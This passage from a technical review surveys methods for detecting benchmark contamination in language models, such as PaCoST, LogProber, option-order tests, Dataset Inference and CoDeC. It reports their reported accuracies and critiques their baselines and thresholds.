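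The method still depends on a good reference model. In the same test, using a smaller model as the reference instead of the original cut the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.789. Results also depend on how the developer fine-tuned the model. On news articles, EZ detected 83% of members when fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Ilić and colleagues leave detection of pretraining data as an open problem.

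Short items also risk being wrongly flagged. At a 10% false-positive rate, the non-members that EZ flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. Many benchmark questions are shorter than that.

### Comparing an item with altered copies of itself

Mattern and colleagues avoid a reference model by asking whether the exact wording matters. They make n slightly altered copies of the text, called neighbours, and use their average loss as the estimate of difficulty:

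$$L(x) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_j).$$

If the model did not train on the text, a neighbour, meaning a slightly altered copy that reads just as naturally, should have about the same loss. The method makes neighbours by replacing one word at a time with an alternative from BERT, a model that predicts missing words. BERT receives a blurred version of the original word instead of a blank, because if "great" were blanked out of "The movie was great", BERT might suggest "bad". With 100 neighbours, the method beat every reference model except the ones trained on the same source, at least at a 1% false-positive rate. With only five neighbours, the share of news summaries it caught fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Replacing two words instead of one halved the share caught.

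The weak point is the assumption that the altered copies are as natural as the original. Any model that has learned a famous quotation will assign it a lower probability when a word is changed, whether or not the benchmark item was in its training data. Changing one number in a worked maths solution makes the arithmetic wrong, and a capable model will have a higher loss on the wrong version even if it has never seen the right one.

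Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, made a copy of each text by swapping random pairs of tokens, which needs no second model. They reported gains of 4.5% to 5.9% in AUROC over the best earlier method on two test sets split by date. But swapping tokens also makes sentences less natural, so part of the difference in loss between a text and its copy comes from broken grammar rather than exposure.

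Program code allows cleaner copies, because renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) renames functions and variables, generates new test cases and runs the original code to make sure the test cases are right. It flags an item only if the original has a lower perplexity than every copy, so the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold. After Qwen2.5-7B had been trained on the leaked items for one round, the method was right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for lower-casing and 50% for zlib. Badly placed thresholds partly explain the two lower figures, since zlib gave almost every item the same verdict.

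This rule produces some false positives by chance. If an unseen item were interchangeable with its n copies, it would have the lowest perplexity with probability 1/(n + 1), or 10% for nine copies. Reducing that to 1% would take 99 copies. The reported accuracy doesn't include these errors, because before the experiment Li and colleagues removed every item whose original already had the lowest perplexity, and the method would have wrongly flagged those items.

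### Correcting for common words

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* proposes a correction called DC-PDD, which uses the frequency of each token in a large public text collection. The researchers took about 15 gigabytes of web text for this. Each token gets the value

$$\alpha_i = \min\big(-p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \ln q(x_i),\; a\big),$$

where q is the token's frequency in the collection and a is a cap that stops a few tokens from dominating. The score is the average over the first occurrence of each distinct token, and a high score points to membership. Without the cap, a token with probability 0.3 counts for about 4.1 if it makes up one in a million tokens, but only 0.9 if it makes up one in twenty. A confident prediction of a rare word is therefore stronger evidence than a confident prediction of "the".

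On Chinese patents split by date, DC-PDD reached AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.689 with two models, compared with 0.643 and 0.637 for Min-K%. This advantage depends largely on the cap. Changing it from 0.01 to either 0.001 or 10 lowers the 0.699 to 0.645. For books with GPT-3, however, the best cap was 10, so a tester without labelled examples can't know which cap to use.

A cap of 0.01 also undoes much of the intended correction. A token with a frequency of one in a million reaches the cap when the model gives it a probability of about 0.0007, and a token with a frequency of one in twenty reaches it at about 0.003. Nearly every token that the model gives a higher probability than that therefore gets the same value, and the score mostly reflects how many tokens the model rates as very unlikely, which makes it similar to Min-K%. Token frequencies also don't account for context. "Francisco" is fairly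 rare, but any model predicts it with confidence after "San".

### Comparing a whole benchmark with other text

A tester can also compare a benchmark's average perplexity with that of other texts, rather than correcting each item. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) uses two baselines: text that was probably in the training data, as a memorised baseline, and text written after the model's release, as a clean one. Both have to match the benchmark in source, format and length. For three reading-comprehension benchmarks built on Wikipedia, Li used articles from the models' training period and articles created in June and July 2023, cut to 107 words. Under GPT-3 and the larger LLaMA models, the benchmarks had clearly lower perplexity than the clean articles, which Li interprets as significant memorisation.

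But the comparison covered only the passages, because no matching new questions and answers were available. It may therefore show only that the models trained on Wikipedia, which nobody disputed. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Li compared quizzes from 2017 to 2023 and found no trend in perplexity by year.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, make their own clean text. They had ChatGPT reword two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, three times each, and compared models' results on the original and reworded versions. One of their measures is the perplexity of the answer. The other is n-gram accuracy, for which the model receives an item up to each of five random points and has to continue it with exactly the right next five tokens, say. This measure needs no probabilities. For either measure M, they compute the relative change

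$$\delta = \frac{|M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{reworded}}|}{M_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%,$$

counted as positive when the model does better on the original. A model with an accuracy of 38.47% on the original and 21.52% on the reworded version has a δ of 44%.

ChatGPT's style may make the reworded text easier or harder to predict. To cancel this effect, Xu and colleagues subtract the δ of the benchmark's test questions from the δ of its training questions, a separate set that developers may legitimately use. Among 31 models, the Aquila2 series had one of the largest differences, and its developers acknowledge in the documentation that they trained it on GSM8K. The differences for LLaMA models and Mistral-7B were near zero.

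A large positive difference mainly shows that a model trained on the training questions, which isn't test contamination. If both the training and test sets leaked, the difference may be close to zero, as it is for a clean model. N-gram accuracy on individual items can help in that case. For example, Qwen-1.8B completed all five passages correctly for 25 items from the MATH test set. But n-gram accuracy misses reformatted data. Aquila2-34B had trained on the entire GSM8K test set but did poorly on exact matches because it kept writing "The answer is" where the benchmark has a row of hash signs.

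### One threshold for every benchmark

A tool once applied to models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, shows how these difficulties play out in practice. It works in four steps:

1. A reference model writes several altered versions of each benchmark item.
2. The tested model computes the perplexity of the original and of each altered version.
3. The tool calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the share of altered versions with a higher perplexity than the original.
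4. It flags the benchmark as contaminated if the score exceeds 0.85.

Dekoninck and colleagues ran it on clean and contaminated versions of Phi-2. The contaminated versions were trained on half of each benchmark's items, either once or five times, and the results below are for that half.

| Benchmark | Score: clean | Score: items seen once | Score: seen five times | Accuracy: clean | Accuracy: seen five times |
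|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 25% | 60% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 44% | 91% |
| MMLU (subset) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 45% | 92% |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 59% | 99.5% |

The tool flagged only one of the eight contaminated cases, GSM8K after five exposures. On ARC, contamination raised accuracy to almost 100% while the tool's score fell slightly.

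A lower threshold would detect contamination on TruthfulQA, but any threshold below 0.55 would flag a clean model on GSM8K. The clean scores differ so much because they depend on how natural the altered versions are compared with the originals, which varies with the type of question. Altered maths solutions may contain errors that raise their perplexity. For ARC and MMLU, the reference model's versions were apparently easier to predict than the original exam questions, even for a model that had seen neither.

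No threshold would work for ARC and MMLU, because contamination hardly changed the score. This is probably because fine-tuning raised only the answer's probability, which has little effect on the perplexity of a whole multiple-choice item. A GSM8K solution is several sentences long, so it has a much larger effect.

A benchmark may also need different thresholds for different models. Xu and colleagues point out that the perplexity gap depends on the model's size, training method and the rest of its training data. A sensible threshold would be the score of an uncontaminated but otherwise identical model plus some margin, but outsiders seldom have such a model.

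### When no clean reference model exists

The obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is the same model before fine-tuning. But if the benchmark was already in the pretraining data, both versions were trained on it, and comparing them shows only what fine-tuning added.

Choosing a reference model is harder when the tested model is a pretrained one. A model trained before the benchmark was published cannot have trained on it, but is usually weaker, so its loss overstates how difficult the items are for the tested model and makes clean items look memorised. A recent model of similar strength gives a better estimate of difficulty, but it probably trained on much of the same web data. If it also trained on the benchmark, its loss will be low too, and comparing the two losses will not reveal the contamination.

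A smaller model from the same family is a common compromise because it is thought to memorise less of the shared data. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* found that, on the Chinese patents, using one raised the AUROC from 0.608 to 0.657 for Baichuan-13B but lowered it from 0.599 to 0.565 for Qwen1.5-14B. GPT-3 had no suitable smaller model in its family.

Corrections based on neighbours, compression or token frequencies don't require a clean model. Except for the lowest-of-all rule in SrDetection, they still require a threshold, which must be set using comparable new items. Xu and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to find such items for every benchmark, so they used rewording instead.

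## Confidence in the answer as a sign of exposure

Most of the scores described so far measure how well a model predicts an item's wording. They can miss contamination completely when a developer has trained the model to predict only the answers, with the questions as context, as often happens in fine-tuning.

For a question x with answer y, the loss on the whole item has two parts:

$$-\ln p(x, y) = -\ln p(x) - \ln p(y \mid x).$$

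Pretraining on a benchmark item lowers the model's perplexity on both the question and the answer. Training on the answer alone makes the model far more certain of the answer but may hardly change the question's perplexity.

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, tested Min-K% on a Llama 2 chat model trained on the answers to multiple-choice questions. Applied to the whole item with a fixed threshold, Min-K% flagged 2% of the questions used in training and 3% of the others. Applied only to the answers, it flagged 86% of the training questions and 40% of the others. The model had learned to give its chosen option a probability close to 1 whether or not the choice was right, so a high score mostly meant that it had answered correctly.

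### PaCoST: confidence before and after rewording

PaCoST (Paired Confidence Significance Testing) compares the model's confidence on each question with its confidence on a reworded version. The comparison takes four steps:

1. A language model rewords each question, keeping its meaning and any numbers.
2. The tested model answers both versions.
3. The tester shows the model each version with the model's own answer and asks whether that answer is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the confidence.
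4. A paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher on the original questions.

If d_i is the confidence on original question i minus the confidence on its reworded version, the test statistic for n questions is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}},$$

where d̄ is the average difference and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. PaCoST flags the benchmark if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a model with no real preference for the originals would produce such a large t less than 5% of the time.

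Suppose confidence is on average 0.01 higher on the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 400 questions, t is 2 and p is about 0.02, so PaCoST flags the benchmark. With 100 questions, t is 1 and p is about 0.16, so it doesn't. The test can pick up a shift much too small to see in any single item, but it can't identify which items leaked.

Zhang, Lin and Wan also tried asking the model about the reference answer instead of its own answer. This version missed the contamination in Llama, perhaps because a model that has memorised the right answer still recognises it after rewording.

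Their controlled tests used WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security that was published after both tested models. They trained each model on the answers to 1,000 of the questions and used 400 others as a check. The table gives the p-values.

| Questions tested | Llama, contaminated | Llama, original | Mistral, contaminated | Mistral, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
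| 1,000 used for training | 0.00000006 | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.46 |
| 400 others | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

PaCoST flagged both contaminated models on the questions they had trained on and gave no false positives. The results were the same with samples of only 100 questions. In further tests on Llama, they also held when the model was trained on questions and answers together, when a different model did the rewording, and across five random seeds.

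The false-positive checks all used WMDP, so they can't rule out false positives on other benchmarks. A clean model's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the original Llama's ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the five seeds. Because the test is one-sided, a p-value of 0.99 means that the model was significantly more confident on the reworded questions than on the originals. Rewording therefore changes confidence even without contamination. On WMDP this made false positives less likely, but on another benchmark rewording could lower confidence and make a clean model look contaminated. That could easily happen if the rewording garbles some questions, and human annotators judged about a tenth of a sample of the rewordings faulty.

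The researchers then tested ten open models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi, Qwen, Yi and DeepSeek families on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. They flagged 24 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs but withheld the models' names. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was flagged for six models, the most of any benchmark. Only one model had no flags on any benchmark.

If all 60 combinations were clean and the test behaved as intended, about three would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction for the number of tests (0.05 divided by 60) leaves seven combinations flagged, including at least one on each benchmark. Nobody outside the companies knows which of the 60 results are correct.

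### Preferring the published order of the options

Multiple-choice questions can be checked for exposure without rewording, by reordering their options. Reordering rarely changes what a question means, so the published order should not be much more probable than the others under a model that never saw the question. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) compute the log-probability of the question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and flag the item if the published order scores highest. If each order were equally likely to score highest, this method would flag 1 four-option item in 24, or about 4%, by chance.

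The method was tested on LLaMA2-7B after further training on 500 MMLU questions (the members), with 500 others as non-members. It identified 62% of the members after one training pass and 97% after ten. But the reported precision implies that it also wrongly flagged 15% to 20% of the non-members, several times the chance rate. With Qwen2-7B and the Chinese exam benchmark CMMLU, it identified 26% of the members after one pass and 98% after five, while wrongly flagging about 5% of the non-members.

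The difference probably comes from how people write exams. They tend to list numbers in ascending order and put "all of the above" last, so a clean model may also assign a higher probability to the published order. Ni and colleagues suspect that either CMMLU's makers or the developers who trained on it shuffled its options. If the makers did it, that would explain why CMMLU's false-positive rate is close to chance. The rate on MMLU may also be high because LLaMA 2's pretraining data already included some of the questions.

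The test can't detect contamination if the training data contained the options in a different order from the published one. For this case, the researchers look for any order whose log-probability stands out from the rest. This method was no better than guessing after one training pass. After ten passes, and with the best of three thresholds, it was right 80% of the time for LLaMA 2 and 85% for Qwen2.

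In a survey of 35 open models, the largest signal came from Qwen2-72B on CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark with five options per question. The model gave the published order of the options the highest probability for 42% of the questions, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. *AnesSuite* (2025) used the same test to check a new anaesthesiology benchmark and found low rates for most models.

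Trying every order becomes impractical for longer lists, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) instead show the model two options at a time and flag the item if the first two options, in their published order, score highest among all pairs. This takes 90 runs for ten options. A simpler way to reduce the number of runs is to drop orders that get nearly the same log-probabilities as others. Using half of the 24 possible orders of four options lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 2 points.

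They simulated leakage with four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and benchmark, they picked 600 questions that the model had answered wrongly and whose text it predicted poorly, then trained it on half of them for ten passes. The ranges in the table cover the four models, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Method | Chance rate | MMLU: caught | MMLU: wrongly flagged | HellaSwag: caught | HellaSwag: wrongly flagged |
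|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 orders | 4% | 87–99% | 24–36% | 67–97% | about 5% |
| Pairs of options | 8% | 99–100% | 30–40% | 85–100% | 7–12% |

False positives stay close to the chance rate on HellaSwag, where the options are possible continuations of a short passage and have no natural order, but on MMLU they are far too common to support a conclusion about a single item. Since 4% is the wrong baseline for MMLU questions, a tester could compare the share of flagged items with the share in new exam questions of the same kind. A text-only method, which checks whether the model can write out the options itself, did better than both order tests on HellaSwag and about as well on MMLU.

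The order test also has the blind spot described at the start of the section, because it depends on the model having learned the text of the options. If a developer trained the model only to output the letter of the right answer, the options were part of the context, and the model may not have learned their order.

### When the model simply knows the answer

A capable model can be certain of an answer because it has worked it out. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) gives the example of asking for the next character in "17817817817817817". Many models will answer "8" with very high probability, although this question is unlikely to be in their training data. Confidence becomes a less reliable sign of exposure as models improve, and reinforcement learning may also make answers more certain without any exposure to the test.

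This misled CDD, a detector that measures how similar a model's sampled answers are, when the same researchers applied it to a Qwen2.5 model on MMLU. CDD flagged the test questions whether or not the researchers had trained the model on them.

LogProber looks only at the question, whose loss depends less on the model's ability than the answer's loss does. It keeps a running total of each token's surprise, which is its negative log-probability. If the first five tokens of a memorised question have surprises of 5, 3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the running total is 5, 8, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3. It flattens once the model can predict the rest from memory. For an unfamiliar question with surprises of 5, 3, 2, 3 and 2, the total keeps climbing to 15.

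Yax and colleagues turn the curve into a number, called the Safe Score, by sorting the values, dividing the area under the curve by the question's length, and taking the logarithm. They treat an item as contaminated if its score is below 1. This criterion is strict because it requires the curve's average height to be below about 2.7, which is the surprise of a single token with a probability of 7%. One arbitrary name or number near the start can push an unseen question over the limit.

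The first test used seven well-known puzzles from psychology, such as the one about a bat and a ball that cost £1.10 together. With the original LLaMA-7B, the famous versions scored an average of −0.40 and newly written equivalents averaged 2.64. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the new puzzles in three ways, showing it each puzzle 30 times.

| What the model trained on | Does LogProber detect it? | Does accuracy rise? |
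|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Question only | Yes | No |
| Answer only, with the question as context | No | Yes |

LogProber therefore misses the kind of contamination that PaCoST was built to find, even though that contamination can raise the benchmark score just as much. It also flags models that have seen a question without its answer, which does not necessarily raise the score.

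LogProber also needs heavy exposure. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 test questions from MMLU or from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The training data contained 100 copies of each question, and the model went through the data five times. At a learning rate of 0.00005, LogProber detected 95% of the MMLU questions and 99% of the programming tasks, with no false positives. At a learning rate ten times smaller, it detected 13% and 1%, respectively.

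Yax and colleagues suggest using question-based and answer-based methods together. If neither method flags an item, they conclude it is probably clean. If only the question looks familiar, the model probably saw it without the answer. If only the answer looks suspicious, the model may have trained on answers alone or may just be good at the task. A comparison like PaCoST's can help tell which, because real ability should carry over to a reworded question.

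### LOS-Net: learning the rule from labelled examples

All the scores above rely on a rule that somebody designed by hand. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, train a small neural network, LOS-Net, to find the rule instead. For each position in a text, LOS-Net receives three inputs:

- the tested model's 1,000 highest token probabilities, sorted from high to low
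- the probability of the token that actually comes next
- that token's rank among all the candidates.

LOS-Net has about a million parameters and outputs a score for whether a text was in the language model's training data, without taking the words themselves as input. The researchers prove that a network of this design can approximate plain loss, Min-K% and Min-K%++ as closely as desired, so in principle it can learn any of these rules or a better one.

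Training LOS-Net requires texts already known to be in or out of the model's training data. For their main test, the researchers used the 50 member and 50 non-member books that Shi and colleagues collected. They trained LOS-Net on excerpts from 80 of the books and tested it on excerpts from the other 20. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
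| Plain loss | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Min-K% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Smaller reference model | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Learned, actual tokens' probability and rank only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| LOS-Net | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

LOS-Net did much better than the hand-made scores that use only the tested model, and it beat the reference model in three of four cases. It needed the other candidates' probabilities to do this, since a similar network without them beat plain loss only on Pythia-6.9B and did slightly worse than plain loss on the other three models.

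On WikiMIA, LOS-Net had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and text length, according to the extended version of the paper (2025). With LLaMA-13B and 32-word passages, it reached 0.93, compared with 0.85 for Min-K%++. Using only the top 1,000 probabilities worked less well on this dataset, so the researchers gave the network the probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Texts known to be in the training data are hard to find for a new commercial model, so the researchers also trained LOS-Net on one model's probabilities and applied it to another without retraining. On the book data, it beat every score that needs no reference in 10 of 12 model pairings, and the reference-based scores in 3.

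Bar-Shalom and colleagues read this as a sign that LOS-Net learns patterns common to different models. But in both datasets the non-members are newer than the members, so LOS-Net may instead have learned to recognise recent writing from a model's probabilities. Keeping each book entirely in the training set or the test set doesn't prevent this, because the test books come from the same two periods as the training books. A rule based on recency would also transfer well between models, as they all assign lower probabilities to recent names and events. A trained network can exploit such a difference more easily than a fixed formula can. A test on members and non-members drawn at random from one source would separate the two explanations. The researchers report contamination results only for books and Wikipedia articles, so it remains unknown whether LOS-Net works on short benchmark questions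 or transfers to them from longer texts.

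## Combining items into a verdict on a whole benchmark

Even good item scores misclassify many items. Averaging over a whole benchmark helps because chance differences between items mostly cancel out, while a shift caused by training remains. PaCoST's t-test and the methods below rely on this.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, describe an item score by its standardised separation:

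$$e = \frac{|\text{mean score of seen items} - \text{mean score of clean items}|}{\text{standard deviation among clean items}}.$$

Suppose a fraction α of a benchmark's m items was in the training data. The benchmark's average score then shifts by α times the gap between the average scores of seen and clean items. The standard error of the benchmark's average is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √m, so the shift is αe√m standard errors, where e is the gap divided by that standard deviation.

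An AUROC of 0.55 is nearly useless for judging a single item. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to an e of about 0.18. For a model that trained on every item, the shift is 1.8 standard errors with 100 items, which could be chance, and 5.6 with 1,000, which is almost certainly not chance.

This calculation assumes that the tester knows what the average would have been without exposure. If the tester's estimate is off by 0.18 standard deviations, perhaps because the questions are slightly easier than the comparison text, a clean benchmark of 1,000 items will also appear shifted by 5.6 standard errors. Adding items makes this false result look more certain. The main difficulty is therefore finding a good baseline, and each method gets its baseline from a different source.

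### The published order against shuffled orders

Oren and colleagues take the baseline from the benchmark itself. A benchmark file lists its items in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The simple version of their test has three steps:

1. Join all the items into one text in their published order and compute its log-probability.
2. Do the same for many random orders.
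3. Count how many random orders have a higher log-probability than the published one.

If a model assigns a higher probability to k of n random orders than to the published order, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 random orders, it can't fall below 0.01, however strong the memorisation. A low p-value also requires the published order to be more probable than nearly all the random ones, and some of those may have a high probability for reasons unrelated to memorisation, for example because they put near-duplicate items side by side.

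The main version therefore cuts the benchmark into consecutive blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 items, and shuffles the items only within each block. For block i, the tester computes

$$s_i = \ln p(\text{block } i \text{ in published order}) - \text{average of } \ln p(\text{block } i \text{ shuffled}).$$

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. A small preference for the published order is enough for a significant result if it is consistent across blocks. The p-value can be arbitrarily small.

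Both orders contain the same items, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file is as likely to assign the higher probability to a shuffled order as to the published one, so the tester knows the false-positive rate in advance. This guarantee is exact for the simple version of the test and approximate for the block version. None of the item scores in the earlier sections has a comparable guarantee.

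To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The block version detected all seven test sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, but none of the three that appeared once. In a second run with one to seven copies, it began to detect some test sets at two copies and became reliable at around four. Bordt and colleagues found that four copies were also enough to inflate scores, though they used different models and training data.

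Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on well-known benchmarks. As a control, they added BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature. Apart from MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, and they consider it borderline given the number of tests.

The test can give false positives when a benchmark's order isn't arbitrary, as it did with MMLU. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for BioMedLM or GPT-2, neither of which can have trained on MMLU. Without those 14 files, the combined p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. These values suggest mild contamination, but the test's guarantee no longer holds because the researchers used test results to choose which files to keep.

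The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual evaluation that ran the order test on open models and counted only p-values below 0.001. It reported contamination for every model except the Gemma base model. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, has several questions on each passage. If questions on the same passage are adjacent in the file, an uncontaminated model will also assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones.

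The test also requires the model to have trained on a verbatim copy of the file in its original order. It can't detect items that reached the training data one at a time, such as through forum posts, and a developer can defeat it by shuffling the file before training. Benchmark makers could remove the doubt about false positives by shuffling their items at random before publication and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

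### Suspect items against unseen ones

Dataset Inference gets its baseline from similar texts that the model can't have seen. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed it for copyright disputes, in which an author may have unpublished drafts to compare with the published chapters. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be a random sample of items that its makers never released. The method has four steps:

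1. Split both the suspect texts and the unseen texts into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 item scores for every text in the A parts, including loss, Min-K%, zlib and comparisons with reference models.
3. Fit a linear regression that weights these scores so as to separate suspect texts from unseen ones.
4. Apply the weights to the B parts and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data.

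The regression is needed because no single score works on every kind of text. For example, a score based on replacing words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers but worse than guessing on medical abstracts. Testing on the B parts prevents a regression fitted to chance patterns in the A parts from producing a positive result.

Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values:

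$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i).$$

They flag the dataset if the combined p-value is below 0.1. This rule is strict, since ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, which is barely low enough to flag the dataset, and ten of 0.02 combine to 0.18, which is too high.

Tests of the method used Pythia models and 20 kinds of text from the Pile, whose training and validation parts are random samples from the same source. With 1,000 texts from each part, the method correctly flagged the training part for all 20 kinds. It produced no false positives when it compared two halves of the validation part. For more than half of the kinds, about 100 texts were enough.

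These results depend on suspect and unseen texts that differ only in membership. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) found that even random sampling doesn't always achieve this. They shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger, fine-tuned a small model on 450 of them and divided the rest into a suspect set and an unseen set. The model had been trained on neither set, so Dataset Inference should have found no difference, but it flagged the suspect posts in all five variants of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier that read only the text could barely tell the sets apart, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

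This happened because each set contained several snippets from each post. Snippets from one post share a topic and vocabulary, so they aren't independent, but the t-test assumes they are. A reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage would have the same problem unless the tester first averaged the scores for each passage.

Unseen texts from the same source are also rare, so Zhao and colleagues generate them. They cut the suspect texts into short snippets, fine-tune a language model on some of them, and use it to write new endings for the rest. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated ones as the unseen set.

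Generated text still differs from human text, so the method has to separate this difference from the effect of training. Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to distinguish real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the tested model's item scores. If the item scores improve the classification, the tested model probably trained on the real texts.

With a p-value threshold of 0.05, this post-hoc variant correctly classified both the training part and the unseen part of 16 Pile sources. But four of the unseen parts had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the original method's threshold of 0.1 would have produced four false positives. The method also depends heavily on the quality of the generated text. When GPT-4 reworded the texts instead, a classifier distinguished the rewordings from the originals with an AUROC of 0.99, and the method no longer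 detected anything.

Both variants need token probabilities, although *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) and *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) propose versions that work from text alone.

### Putting other items in front

A third kind of baseline comes from giving the model some text to read before the item. In *ReCaLL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the tester puts a prefix P, made up of texts known not to be in the training data, in front of the text x and computes

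$$\text{ReCaLL}(x) = \frac{\text{mean log-probability of } x \text{ after } P}{\text{mean log-probability of } x \text{ alone}}.$$

Unfamiliar context tends to disturb the model's predictions more for a memorised text than for a new one. If such context lowers a member's mean log-probability from −2.0 to −2.4, the ratio of the second value to the first is 1.2. For a non-member that stays at −2.5, the ratio is 1.0.

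ReCaLL reached an average AUROC of about 0.90 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.75 for Min-K%++. On MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same sources, its averages were only 0.53 to 0.57. WikiMIA's non-members are all recent articles, and the prefix was also made up of recent articles. It may therefore have helped the model predict other recent articles whether or not the model had memorised anything. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) also objects that the prefixes came from known non-members in the test set, an advantage the competing methods didn't have.

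CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) turns this idea into a test of a whole dataset and needs no known non-members. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe the following steps:

1. Compute the mean log-probability of an item on its own.
2. Put a randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front and compute the mean log-probability of the original item again, leaving out its first ten tokens.
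3. Subtract the first value from the second and average the difference over five random choices.
4. Repeat this for every item and report the share whose log-probability fell.

With Δ(x) for the difference in step 3 and N for the number of items, the score is

$$S = \frac{\text{number of items with } \Delta(x) < 0}{N} \times 100\%.$$

If the dataset is new to the model, another item from it is useful context because it shows the format, style and typical content. For example, a single GSM8K problem made most tokens of another GSM8K problem easier for Pythia to predict. If the model was trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and may interfere with what the model has memorised. CoDeC counts only whether each log-probability rose or fell, so its score has the same scale for every model, and a hundred items give a fairly stable result.

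Zawalski and colleagues validated CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. They compared datasets from the training data with datasets published later. CoDeC's AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 0.999, compared with 0.896 for zlib, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.757 for plain loss.

The comparison is an easier test than these figures suggest, because the two groups contain different kinds of data. The training datasets were mostly large, varied collections such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, single books, news and system logs. Maths problems in a benchmark share a format, so seeing one helps a model predict the others far more than seeing one Wikipedia article helps it predict the next. Some of the separation could therefore appear even if the model had trained on none of the data. The comparison also puts plain loss at a disadvantage,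 since it was never meant to compare maths problems with web pages.

A mixture of four unrelated datasets scored between 37% and 57%, depending on the model, so variety alone doesn't explain scores near 100%. Fine-tuning provides better evidence because the dataset stays the same and only the model's exposure to it changes. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on various datasets, the score for the dataset used in fine-tuning rose above 90% every time.

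Zawalski and colleagues tracked OLMo 7B's scores during training and found that they had nearly reached their final values about 2% of the way through. The model can't have seen most of the sampled texts by then, so the high scores must largely reflect familiarity with that kind of text. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also had high scores on MMLU questions it hadn't seen.

The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it. They advise comparing several models on the same benchmark, because an outlier can be suspicious even below 80%. In their audit of more than 40 models on popular benchmarks, most scores were well below the warning level. A few came close, including those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the AIME 2024 maths competition and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MATH-500.

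The warning level failed completely for one model in the audit, GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset. This happened because its training for chat and reasoning had left it poor at continuing ordinary text. It tended to end the text or switch to a dialogue instead.

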